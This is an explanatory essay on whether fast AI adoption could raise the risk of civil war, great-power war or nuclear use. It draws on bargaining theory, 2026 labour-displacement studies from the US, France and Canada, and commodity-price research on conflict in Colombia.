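# Economic and political upheaval from rapid AI adoption as a cause of war and state instability

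## The claim and the ideas needed to judge it

Some researchers in political science and AI governance (the study of the rules and institutions that shape how people build and use AI) argue that a fast AI transition could raise the risk of civil conflict, war between great powers and the use of nuclear weapons. The AI transition is the period in which AI takes over a large share of the work people now do. They mean wars among people and between states, which the economic and political shock of AI would make more likely.

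The argument has four steps. AI spreads quickly through the economy. This shifts income between groups of people or power between countries. Institutions such as welfare systems, parliaments, alliances and treaties fail to adjust in time, and violence follows within or between states. Any of these steps may not happen. AI may spread slowly, new jobs may replace the old ones, a government may tax the winners and pay the losers, and most people with a grievance never take up arms.

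Rapid AI adoption could lead to war or state instability by three main routes. The first is through workers. Labour displacement, the loss of jobs or working hours to machines, can lower earnings and therefore the opportunity cost of fighting, which is what a person gives up by joining an armed group. The second is through governments, which may lose tax revenue as wages shrink and may also lose legitimacy, the belief among citizens and officials that a government has the right to command them. The third is through the balance of power between countries, since AI could make one state much richer and better armed than its rivals within a few years.

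| Route | Civil conflict | Great-power war | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced workers | Direct: armed groups can recruit more cheaply, and more people have cause to protest | Indirect: a leader may pick a foreign quarrel to distract from trouble at home | Only by way of a war |
| Weakened governments | Direct: police and courts stop working, and rebels meet less resistance | Indirect: a collapsing state can draw in its neighbours | Possible if a nuclear state loses control of its weapons |
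| Shifting national power | Mostly through foreign backing for rebels | Direct: a declining state may fight before it falls further behind | Direct: a state may fear losing its ability to retaliate |

Most people think first of unemployment, but of the effects of rapid AI adoption, it would take the most steps to lead to the use of a nuclear weapon. AI adoption can also shift power between countries without causing any unemployment.

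"Civil conflict" ranges from riots and coups to civil war. Researchers usually define a civil war as armed conflict between a government and a domestic opponent that causes at least 1,000 battle deaths in a calendar year, and datasets often count smaller conflicts separately. The threshold matters when reading statistics because a shock may double the number of riots without changing the number of civil wars.

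### Where the worry came from

The worry entered AI governance largely through Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who had worked on great-power war and peace and who turned to AI after the program AlphaGo mastered the board game Go in 2016. In a January 2018 talk at Stanford University, *Governing the AI Revolution*, Dafoe (2018) listed labour displacement, volatile national power and strategic instability together. That May, Wiblin and Harris (2018) published *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, in which Dafoe argued that existing algorithms, given more data, sensors and computers, could already produce extreme risks. Dafoe named four: mass unemployment and inequality; a return to economic nationalism, with each country building up its own AI champion; surveillance and robotic repression, which would remove the protection citizens have when soldiers refuse to fire on them; and sensors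 good enough to find the submarines that carry nuclear missiles. In *AI Governance*, a research agenda finished that August, Dafoe (2018) added preventive war between great powers and asked how job losses would affect governments' legitimacy.

These early works mostly described the dangers separately. Dafoe (2022), in *AI Governance*, a chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, came closer to connecting them. Dafoe hypothesised that a general-purpose technology, such as the steam engine or electricity, shifts wealth and power. People who expect to lose from the shift would mobilise, with results ranging from minor regulation to revolution, and countries that expect to rise or fall might become aggressive. Because expecting these changes is enough to provoke a reaction, unrest or conflict could start before many jobs are lost.

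By 2025 defence researchers were debating a related issue, the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. The debate appears in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. Its editors accept that AGI may have profound effects on economies and institutions, but add that these need not lead to direct conflict between states. This is a fair objection to the last step of the claim, from upheaval to war, and answering it requires evidence as well as theory.

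### Existential risk factors

Part of the interest in the claim comes from people who study existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Hardly any war would cause either, but war still counts as what the philosopher Toby Ord calls an existential risk factor, something that raises the chance of an existential catastrophe without being one itself.

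In an 80,000 Hours interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Ord explained the idea by imagining a button that removes any chance of a great-power war over the coming century. He guessed that pressing it would reduce total existential risk by about a tenth, because countries would cooperate more on other dangers and build fewer weapons. Ord puts the total risk for the century at one in six, so a tenth of it is between one and two percentage points. That is well above the risk from asteroids, which could destroy humanity directly. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* points out that AI could change the global balance of power in ways that make such a war more likely.

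One can ask the same question about anything, including mass unemployment or weak governments. The answers do not add up to the total, because removing one factor also removes part of the others. Ord also describes security factors, which lower the risk as they increase, and gives better education as a possible example. Redistributing the gains from AI could be another.

Ord thinks the concept is dangerous as well as useful, because almost every worthy cause affects existential risk somehow, and people can use the idea to justify whatever they already wanted to work on. There is more reason to suspect this with economic upheaval than with war, because upheaval has to make war more likely, and war then has to make catastrophe more likely. In the same 80,000 Hours interview, Ord warned about arguments that need two disasters at once. If two independent events each have a 1 in 100 chance of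 happening, the chance of both is 1 in 10,000. The steps from AI to upheaval, war and catastrophe are presumably not independent, but anyone who relies on this argument has to show how much each step raises the chance of the next.

### Why fighting needs an explanation

War is rare even though anger and rivalry are common. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) started from the fact that both sides lose lives and money in a war and know this beforehand. Each would be better off agreeing at once to whatever the war would have settled. Leaders may be irrational, or they may leave soldiers and citizens to bear the losses. Fearon granted that both things matter but set them aside to ask how war could happen between sensible leaders who take all of these losses into account.

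A and B can divide a prize worth 1, such as a stretch of territory, in any way they like. If they fight, each has an even chance of taking all of it, and the war costs each side 0.1. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 − 0.1 = 0.4 to A, and the same to B. Each therefore prefers any share above 0.4 to war, and B gets more than 0.4 whenever A gets less than 0.6. So any split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 is better than war for both of them. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. If A wins with probability *p*, and the war costs A and B *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, the range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>, so its width is the sum of the two costs.

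If A becomes stronger, so that it would win eight times in ten, the range moves up to between 0.7 and 0.9 but stays the same width. A gets a larger share, but the two sides still have no reason to fight. This is a problem for any simple version of the AI argument in which a gap between countries or classes produces violence by itself.

The result rests on three assumptions. Both sides must accept that there is a true probability of victory, even if they disagree about what it is. Neither side can be fond of gambling. And the prize must be divisible, or the two sides must be able to make up the difference with money or other concessions. Fearon thinks these assumptions are not very demanding. Princes used to sell and partition land, the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell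 2006) shows that even if the prize can't be divided, there is still some agreement that both sides would prefer to fighting, but the problem is getting them to abide by it.

If a better deal always exists, something must stop the two sides from reaching it. Sometimes the obstacle is private information. Suppose A and B each believe that they would win seven times in ten. Each then values war at 0.6, and no division of 1 gives both of them that much. Neither can simply trust what the other says about its strength, because each gains by exaggerating. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan's leaders had a much better idea than Russia's of how their forces would do. Saying so would not have convinced Russia's leaders, and explaining the plan of attack might have ruined it. States that conceal or bluff about how good their AI is could end up in the same position.

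### The commitment problem

The other obstacle matters more for AI. Suppose both sides in the even match know that by next year A would win eight times in ten. They could split the prize equally today, but next year A could hold out for at least 0.7 of it, and perhaps nearly 0.9, since B would get only 0.1 from fighting. B would gladly keep the peace in return for a promise that the split will stay equal, and A would gladly make that promise, because a war now, while the match is even, would hurt A too. But no court or police force could hold A to the promise, and once A is strong it will have every reason to ask for more.

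This is a commitment problem. A peaceful deal would suit both sides, but one side cannot credibly promise to keep it once its power has grown. B, the declining state, may then decide to fight now, depending on how its coming loss compares with what it would lose in a war. This can happen even if neither side is misinformed or bent on conquest. B need not expect an attack either, because in Fearon's account the declining state fears the peace terms it will have to accept later.

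The same thing can happen inside a country. Powell finds it in models of coups and long civil wars as well as wars between states. Suppose the owners of AI offer displaced workers a permanent income in return for calm. The workers can strike if the payments stop, but only while firms still need some labour. Dafoe, in the 2022 chapter, suggests that new technology has favoured labour and liberal institutions for two centuries, arguably because economies and armies had a use for both, and that this may not last. Workers who see their leverage shrinking would have good reason to doubt that anyone will enforce the promise in twenty years, and some might prefer a confrontation while they can still win. This is an extrapolation from the theory and has not been tested in any country. The danger depends heavily on the state of governments, because working courts, elections and tax offices can hold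 the owners to their promise. If those institutions have decayed, the two groups are in much the same position as A and B.

### Speed and size

Now suppose the prize is an income that A and B divide every year, and that A's chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.8 by 0.01 a year. Each year B loses only a little by waiting, and A can make up for it by giving B a somewhat larger share of that year's income. If the whole rise comes in one year, B stands to lose about 0.3 of the income in every later year, which can total more than this year's entire income. A could make up the rest only by promising B more in later years, and B has no reason to trust those promises. Powell's conclusion is therefore about shifts that are both large and rapid, since a shift of the same size doesn't create this problem when it is spread over many years.

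Slower change is also easier to absorb. Over thirty years, a shrinking trade loses most of its members to retirement, and voters get several chances to change the tax system. Neither helps much if the change takes only three years. Dafoe made a similar point about international politics in the 2018 agenda, writing that AI could alter the conditions of nuclear strategy before states have developed the understandings, norms and institutions to cope.

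Researchers disagree about whether a faster race to AGI would be more dangerous. In the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period before AGI arrives in which states have to guess at each other's capabilities, and that a faster and more transparent race could be safer. Miles Brundage thinks the pace itself is the danger, because rivals in a hurry cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument seems to depend on transparency at least as much as on speed, and the Japanese example is a reason to doubt that rivals would be open with each other. Her remedy also addresses misjudgement and would do little about a commitment problem, in which both sides can already see the shift in power coming.

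### Hard times and war

Poor countries have more civil wars than rich ones, and wars have sometimes followed slumps, but neither fact shows that hard times cause war. War damages economies, so it may be the cause of the hardship. An expected war can even cause a slump before it starts, because investors take their money out. A corrupt or weak government can also cause both poverty and rebellion, in which case higher wages alone might do little to prevent rebellion.

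To get round this, researchers look for changes in income that local politics could not have caused, such as those from a drought or a fall in the world price of a crop, and check whether fighting follows. Even a clear result leaves some doubt about how the change in income led to fighting. A drought may cause rebellion by making farmhands poor enough to join it, or by emptying the treasury that pays the police.

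It is even harder to draw conclusions about AI from droughts, because a drought makes a whole district poorer. Dafoe reports in the 2022 chapter that economists overwhelmingly believe AI will create enough wealth to make everyone better off, though whether it does depends on how countries distribute that wealth. Wages could fall while national income rises. The government would then have more money to buy off discontent, provided it could collect the taxes, but control of the government would also be worth more to anyone considering seizing it.

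## How fast AI is displacing workers

Headline figures in mid-2026 showed little sign that AI was displacing workers. The US unemployment rate was 4.2% in June, a level the Federal Reserve associates with full employment, and there were roughly as many job vacancies as unemployed people. Peter McCrory, head of economics at the AI company Anthropic, cited these figures in a July essay and concluded that AI had not yet had a significant effect on the American labour market. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that McCrory also compared workers by how many of their tasks people use Anthropic's model, Claude, to automate. Unemployment had not risen any faster among workers with many such tasks than among those with few.

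McCrory works for Anthropic, which sells AI, and might be expected to reassure people. But the essay is in tension with the warnings of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. Low unemployment in 2026 doesn't refute Amodei, because the five years run until 2030, but nearly all of the predicted rise would still have to happen by then.

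### Young workers and the jobs they didn't get

Unemployment statistics are poor at capturing jobs lost because employers never advertise them. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, looked for these losses in records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. They followed a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could do.

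Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. That left young workers' employment in the exposed occupations 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others; a year earlier, the gap was 15%. Experienced workers show no similar gap, and employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the two most exposed groups rose by about 10%.

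The employment gap between young workers in the most and least exposed jobs came from slower hiring. Separations, which include both resignations and layoffs, became less common among young workers, and fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. The losses also depend on how people use AI. Using Anthropic's data on requests to Claude, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand whole tasks to the model, but found no such pattern where users mostly work alongside it.

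The study rightly avoids claiming that AI caused all of the decline in young workers' employment. Their employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for how many graduates work in each occupation halves the difference to about 9 points, which is only weakly distinguishable from zero. Graduates may be struggling for a reason unrelated to AI. Or AI may be good at exactly what universities teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect the study set out to measure.

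The timing also complicates the case that AI caused the decline. Iscenko and Millet (2026) point out that vacancies in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release, and argue that the later fall in employment is the delayed result of a hiring freeze that had already begun. The freeze explains the start of the decline better than its length. The gap was still widening in mid-2026, long after American interest rates had peaked, and the effects of a 2022 freeze should have worn off by then. AI is probably responsible for some of the 19%, but the payroll data can't show how much.

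### France and Canada

France looks similar to the United States. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study for the French central bank by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022. The study covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026), and Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the shortfall at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Firms also ended fewer contracts, and those that used AI intensively employed about as many people overall as those that didn't. The Irish government reached much the same view of Ireland, according to Gizmodo's *AI is starting to show an impact in early career jobs*. It found that the adjustment has come mainly through hiring,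 with few existing workers losing their jobs.

Economists at Statistics Canada, the national statistics office, examined labour force surveys of people aged 15 to 64 from January 2006 to August 2026 and found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased job separations. CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) gives their figures for workers aged 15 to 29, comparing the six months before November 2022 with the six months before August 2026. The hiring rate fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with low exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs where AI could more easily substitute for people. If AI were the main cause of the decline, the hiring rate should have fallen more in the second group.

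Hiring in coding-intensive jobs fell from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study, suspects that firms hired too many programmers during the pandemic and have been correcting for it since. Mehdi also mentions American tariffs and sudden changes in immigration, which affected young Canadians at the same time as AI did.

### Why the studies can all be right

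Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts. In the ADP records, people aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of all workers, and 57% of them held jobs in the two most exposed groups at the start. An 11% fall in employment among that 57% amounts to at most about 0.6% of all jobs in the sample. Total employment in the same firms grew by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4%. These figures somewhat overstate growth in the wider economy because the fixed set of firms excludes any that went out of business. A loss of this size can be serious for the workers affected without noticeably changing the national unemployment rate.

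McCrory's comparison would also miss many of the people affected. American statisticians classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never had a job doesn't count as an unemployed programmer or paralegal. A graduate who waits tables or stays on at university instead doesn't count as unemployed at all.

The Canadian findings are harder to reconcile with the American ones. One possible reason is that the Canadian study uses a 15-to-29 age group. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a far smaller effect among 26- to 30-year-olds than among those just below them, so the wider group would dilute any effect on new graduates. Another possible reason is that the Canadian study relies on a survey, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a less pronounced gap in American national surveys than in the ADP records. Or the Canadian economists may be right, and part of the American pattern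 may be an ordinary hiring slump that happened to hit office workers. Under any of these explanations, displacement so far is modest and mostly affects people who did not yet have jobs.

### The arithmetic of unemployment

How far is this from a shock that could unsettle a country? It helps to think of unemployment as a pool with a flow in and a flow out. Let *s* be the share of workers who lose their jobs each month, *f* the share of jobless people who find one, and *u* the unemployment rate. Each month *s*(1 − *u*) of the labour force falls into the pool and *fu* climbs out. The rate stops changing when the two flows are equal, and solving for *u* gives

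*u* = *s* / (*s* + *f*).

If each month 1% of workers lose their jobs and 25% of the jobless find work, unemployment settles at 1/26, or 3.8%. Changing these two rates, separately and then together, gives the following results.

| Lose a job each month (*s*) | Find a job each month (*f*) | Unemployment rate | Average time out of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25% | 3.8% | 4 months |
| 1.5% | 25% | 5.7% | 4 months |
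| 1% | 15% | 6.3% | 6.7 months |
| 1.5% | 15% | 9.1% | 6.7 months |

A wave of layoffs that raises the chance of losing a job (*s*) by half does slightly less damage here than a slowdown in rehiring with no extra layoffs. The ratio of unemployed to employed people is *s*/*f*, where *f* is the chance of finding a job, so halving *f* raises the ratio as much as doubling *s*. Slow rehiring also keeps people out of work longer, which uses up their savings and skills. Newspapers count layoffs because companies announce them, but nobody announces how long laid-off workers have been looking for a job.

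The formula also shows how the job market can weaken without a rise in unemployment. If *s* falls to 0.8% a month and *f* to 20%, unemployment stays at 3.8%, but the average search takes five months instead of four. Something similar seems to have happened in the United States, where both hiring and separations have fallen since 2022. The danger is that separations could rise again while hiring stays low. If layoffs pushed *s* back to 1% while *f* stayed at 20%, unemployment would rise to 4.8%, even if AI had no new effect.

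Some direct evidence on *f* comes from Anthropic researchers, who reported in March 2026 that 22- to 25-year-olds had become 14% less likely to find work in exposed occupations. Digital Applied (2026) notes that this result is only marginally significant. If everyone's chance of finding work fell by 14%, from 25% a month to 21.5%, unemployment would rise from 3.8% to 4.4%, which would be unpleasant but far below Amodei's range.

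Unemployment would reach 20%, the top of that range, only with far larger changes. If rehiring stayed at 25% a month, employers would have to lay off 6.25% of all workers every month. If layoffs stayed at 1%, the rehiring rate *f* would have to fall to 4%, and the average jobless person would look for work for more than two years. The fall in rehiring seems easier to imagine if AI can do the jobs that displaced people would normally move into. Unemployment would also rise quickly after a sudden shock. In the table's worst case, it would pass 8% within a year, and many legislatures need longer than that to pass a welfare reform.

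The unemployment rate misses some displaced workers. People who give up looking for work are counted neither as unemployed nor as part of the labor force, and an accountant who takes a warehouse job counts as employed. A country could therefore have low unemployment and many displaced workers, with the damage showing up in wages.

### The case for a fast shock

The best reason to expect much faster displacement is how quickly the models are improving. METR, a non-profit that tests AI, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found in November 2026 that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and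 that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. METR had originally estimated that they doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

A horizon that doubles every seven months grows a little more than threefold in a year, while one that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold. If the faster rate continued until late 2027, models would complete tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks. Nobody knows whether it will continue, but a firm deciding today whether to train a junior programmer for five years has to take the possibility seriously.

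METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares AI models with people who know little about the project, such as new recruits or freelancers. An experienced employee who already knows the project would be quicker. So the models have been catching up first with the kind of worker whose hiring has fallen.

AI may also be speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably accounted for most of the increase (summarised in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Outsiders can't properly check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

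*Economists, Tech Leaders Warn AI Could Bring 'Large-Scale Job Displacement'* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a group of economists and technology leaders told governments, companies and the public to prepare for AI's deep impact on the economy, and warned of possible "large-scale job displacement". The joint warning is evidence that well-informed people take the possibility seriously, but it is little evidence of when displacement would happen. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, gave a more specific forecast in an August essay. He expects customer support, software engineering and paralegal work to disappear first, and construction and hospitality to shift towards robots by the end of the decade (Pringle, 2026, *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks*). If robots did arrive that soon, the manual jobs that office workers might fall back on would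 be disappearing at the same time, and *f* would worsen the most.

### The case for a slow one

A model may be able to do a task without being reliable enough for an employer to depend on it. A 50% success rate, for example, would be poor for a payroll department. METR's tasks come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it expects time horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Models do worse where success is hard to check. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). McCrory notes that people don't use Claude for every task in any occupation in the US government's catalogue. People still have to do the remaining tasks and catch the model's mistakes.

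Firms also need time to reorganise. In early 2026, the Banque de France surveyed about 7,000 French firms (Genre and Parpais, 2026). About two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees used generative AI, mainly in support functions, but only 31% of the firms using it said they had already seen productivity gains. Over the next three years, the firms, which make the hiring decisions, expected larger gains and a moderately negative effect on employment, far short of a collapse. McCrory doesn't expect AI to make American unemployment noticeably higher by mid-2027.

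AI may also create as much work as it removes. A firm that becomes more productive can cut its prices, sell more and need more people, some of them for tasks that did not exist before. *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand* (Aghion, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) found that French firms that adopted AI between 2017 and 2020 later increased both sales and employment. The AI of that period was much less capable, and the growing firms may have taken customers from rivals, which then shrank. But a newer survey of manufacturing and service firms across the euro area also found that those using AI most intensively tend to expect faster employment growth (Banque de France, May 2026).

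Computer programming is an exception. In both France and the United States, employment in the sector has fallen over the past two years while the value of its output has risen, according to the French statistics office, INSEE (2026). This pattern would be expected if AI were displacing programmers and demand were not growing quickly enough to offset the losses.

The case for slow displacement is stronger for the period so far and the next year or so than for later years, because most of the obstacles it relies on will fade as firms learn and models become more reliable. A long delay in adoption could even make the eventual shock sharper. If models improve tenfold a year while firms take several years to catch up, employers will be able to automate much more work than they have, and a recession might give many of them a reason to do so at once. Powell's argument about shifts that are both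 large and rapid would then apply to the labour market, even though AI had been around for years.

A fast shock would also look different from the pattern so far, with more separations and with losses spreading to people in their thirties and forties. There are faint signs of rising separations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California, and the French treasury (DG Trésor) says in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) that the earliest redundancies attributable to AI have come mainly in finance and IT.

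### Who is exposed

Exposure to AI is highest in desk work such as programming, customer service, data entry, legal support and much of finance. It is low for bricklayers, nurses and farmers, at least until robots improve. This pattern is unusual for automation. Exposed workers earn about 47% more than unexposed ones, according to figures relayed by Digital Applied, so many have savings and qualifications to fall back on. They also have the confidence to challenge a government.

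Rich countries are the most exposed because desk work is concentrated there. The countries with the most civil wars are mostly poor, and far more of their people farm or trade informally, work that language models can do little to replace. So the countries where AI could soon displace the most workers are mostly not those where displaced workers are most likely to take up arms. This weakens the simplest version of the argument, in which job losses lead directly to rebellion. It does less to weaken the argument that upheaval in great powers could lead to war or instability, since the United States and other rich nuclear-armed states are among the most exposed.

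Exporters of office services are a partial exception. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) discusses Banque de France figures according to which the easier a job is to do from home, the easier it is to automate. Companies can often send such work abroad, and India and the Philippines have built large software and call-centre industries on it. When an American bank replaces a call centre in Manila with AI, Philippine workers lose their wages while most of the savings go to the United States, so the Philippine government has people to support and no new profits to tax. The layoffs and lost wages would not appear in the American, French or Canadian data. India and the Philippines have also fought armed insurgencies for decades, but their call-centre workers and programmers are mostly educated and urban, unlike the typical recruit to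 a rural rebellion.

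## Lower wages and the incentive to take up arms

When wages fall, people give up less income by fighting, so recruits should be cheaper. But machines that push wages down usually also make the country richer, which leaves more to fight over. *Workers, Warriors, and Criminals* (Dal Bó and Dal Bó, 2008) models both effects, and much of the statistical work on incomes and civil conflict tests the model's predictions.

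### Choosing between work and seizure

Their model describes a small country with two industries. One, like oil, uses a lot of capital per worker, and the other, like coffee, uses a lot of labour. A third activity, seizing what the two industries make, produces nothing and in the basic version needs only labour. It ranges from stealing car stereos to running a guerrilla army that taxes a region. Workers move freely between the three and go wherever they earn most, with no role for ideology, ethnic hatred or fear.

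Let *x* be the amount of labour people spend on seizing and *A*(*x*) the share of the country's output they get. *A* rises with *x*, but more and more slowly, because thieves get in each other's way. The country has *K* units of capital, each earning *r*, and *L* units of labour, each earning a wage *w* if it is at work. Since *x* units of labour are not at work, total output is worth *rK* + *w*(*L* − *x*). The people who seize output divide it equally, so each unit of their labour earns

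[*A*(*x*)/*x*] × [*rK* + *w*(*L* − *x*)].

A worker earns *w* but loses the fraction *A*(*x*) of it to theft, and keeps [1 − *A*(*x*)]*w*. If seizing paid better than working, people would leave their jobs for it until the crowding brought the two back into line. So the two amounts must be equal. When we multiply them out, the term −*A*(*x*)*w* appears on both sides and cancels, leaving

*A*(*x*)/*x* = *w* / (*rK* + *wL*).

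The left side is the average share of output that a unit of seizing labour brings in, which falls as *x* grows. If we choose units so that *L* equals 1, the right side is *w*/(*rK* + *w*), which is the labour share, the part of national income that would go to workers if everyone were at work. When the labour share falls, the left side has to fall too, which happens only if more people take up seizing.

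If *A*(*x*) is 0.1√*x*, the left side is 0.1/√*x*, and *x* equals 0.01 divided by the square of the labour share.

| Labour share | Labour spent on seizing | Share of output seized |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| 50% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| 40% | 6.3% | 2.5% |

A fall in the labour share from 60% to 40% more than doubles the amount of labour that goes into seizing. This is only an illustration, because nobody has measured *A*(*x*) for a real country, and the result depends heavily on its shape. With *x* raised to the power 0.2 instead of the square root, the same fall in the labour share would increase seizing by about two-thirds. With a power of 0.8, it would increase seizing more than sevenfold.

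In the equation, seizing depends on wages as a share of total income, not on their level. Suppose national income is 100, of which workers get 60. AI then raises national income to 180, of which workers get 72. Every worker is 20% better off, but the labour share has fallen from 60% to 40%, so seizing rises just as it does in the table. A disaster that halves both wages and profits leaves seizing unchanged. The model therefore doesn't support the view that AI will keep the peace by making everyone richer, or the view that poverty leads straight to violence.

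### Where the wages come from

The table treats the labour share as a number we can choose. In the model, the wage *w* and the return on capital *r* follow from the technology for making the two goods and from their prices, which the world market sets. Competition makes the cost of producing each good equal its price. This gives one equation for each industry, and together the two equations determine *w* and *r*. As long as the country keeps producing both goods, the number of people engaged in seizing affects neither.

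If the capital-intensive industry becomes more productive, it expands and draws capital and workers out of the other industry. But the shrinking industry releases more workers for each unit of capital than the growing one would hire at existing wages, so wages have to fall before everyone can find work. Wages can fall this way even if the new technology doesn't save labour, but they fall more easily if it does, as is the case with many uses of AI.

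In one of Dal Bó and Dal Bó's hypothetical economies, wages and profits start out equal. A 10% gain in the productivity of the capital-intensive industry raises the return on capital by 21% and lowers wages by 9%, which reduces the labour share from 50% to 43%. With the formula they chose for *A*(*x*), the share of labour spent on theft rises from 10% to 26%, and the country produces slightly less than it did before the productivity gain. Larger gains can leave even the owners of capital worse off, because they lose more to theft than they gain from the technology. No single firm can prevent this by refusing the technology, since its competitors would adopt it anyway.

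By the same reasoning, technology could also reduce conflict. If the labour-intensive industry becomes more productive, wages rise relative to everything else and fewer people fight. AI might have this effect if it made nurses, builders or small farmers much more productive without replacing them.

All of this describes the long run, when capital can move from one industry to another. Over a few years, the capital in oil wells can't move, and an oil boom may raise wages across the country. Dal Bó and Dal Bó show that fighting can still increase if the value of what can be seized rises faster than wages.

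They also ask what a government could do. A wage subsidy funded by a tax on capital draws people back to work and reduces seizing. An equal lump sum for everyone doesn't, because people get it whether or not they fight. In the last row of the table, where the labour share is 40%, the government would have to add about 51% to wages to bring seizing back to its level at a labour share of 60%. This would require a tax of about 33% on capital income.

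This result counts against proposals to give everyone a basic income if AI takes their jobs. It is probably too pessimistic, since the model leaves out desperation and resentment, both of which a basic income might relieve. A government can also make the payment work much like a wage by cutting off people who join an armed group, though it would have to know who they are.

### Coffee and oil in Colombia

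War can cause poverty and dependence on oil, as well as result from them. When people leave their jobs to fight, capital-intensive industries such as oil make up more of the economy. Researchers can avoid confusing cause and effect by using world prices, because fighting in one Colombian valley does not affect the world price of coffee.

Dube and Vargas (2009), in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, used this idea to study Colombia's civil war, which involved left-wing guerrillas, right-wing paramilitaries and the government. Their data, taken from 25 newspapers and reports by Catholic priests in remote areas, cover more than 21,000 violent events in over 950 municipalities between 1988 and 2005. They compared how violence changed with the world price of coffee in places that grew a lot of it and places that grew little.

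Coffee prices fell by 68% between 1997 and 2003. According to the final estimates, this led to 18% more guerrilla attacks, 31% more paramilitary attacks and 14% more deaths in the average coffee-growing municipality than in places without coffee. Wages and working hours also fell further in the coffee areas, which is consistent with the explanation that people gave up less income by fighting. In the 2009 draft, the estimated increases in guerrilla and paramilitary attacks were only 4% and 7%, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

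Higher oil prices had the opposite effect. The price of oil rose by 137% between 1998 and 2005, and paramilitary attacks in the average oil-producing municipality rose by about 14% more than elsewhere. Oil employs few people, so the boom gave potential recruits little reason to stay at work. But it brought royalties to municipal governments, and armed groups could get that money by bribing or threatening mayors. They also stole oil by drilling many holes in the main pipeline.

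Dube and Vargas also considered whether farmers who lost money on coffee had switched to coca, the raw material of cocaine, and so brought drug violence to their areas, but satellite images showed no extra coca planting in the coffee areas. The pattern also held for other goods: violence rose when prices fell for sugar, bananas, palm oil and tobacco, as it did with coffee, and when prices rose for coal and gold, as it did with oil.

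The armed groups in Colombia competed with employers for workers. Paramilitaries reportedly paid regular salaries above the legal minimum wage. Some former members of FARC, the largest guerrilla force, said the group paid them only occasionally but fed and clothed them, which was reason enough to join in hard times. Few places could fit the model better, so the result may not apply elsewhere.

### Does the pattern hold elsewhere?

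Hundreds of studies have examined commodity prices and civil conflict, and many of them disagree. *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?* (Blair, Christensen and Rudkin, 2020) searched more than 3,300 records and kept the 46 studies that used price changes local politics could not have caused. There was enough information to put 88 estimates from 37 of these studies on a common scale.

On average, price rises had no effect on conflict, but different goods had opposite effects. As in Colombia, fighting decreased when farm prices rose and increased when oil prices rose. It also increased with the price of diamonds and gold that people dig up by hand. That work employs a lot of people, so higher prices should have raised the opportunity cost of fighting, but diamonds and gold are also easy to steal, which seems to have mattered more.

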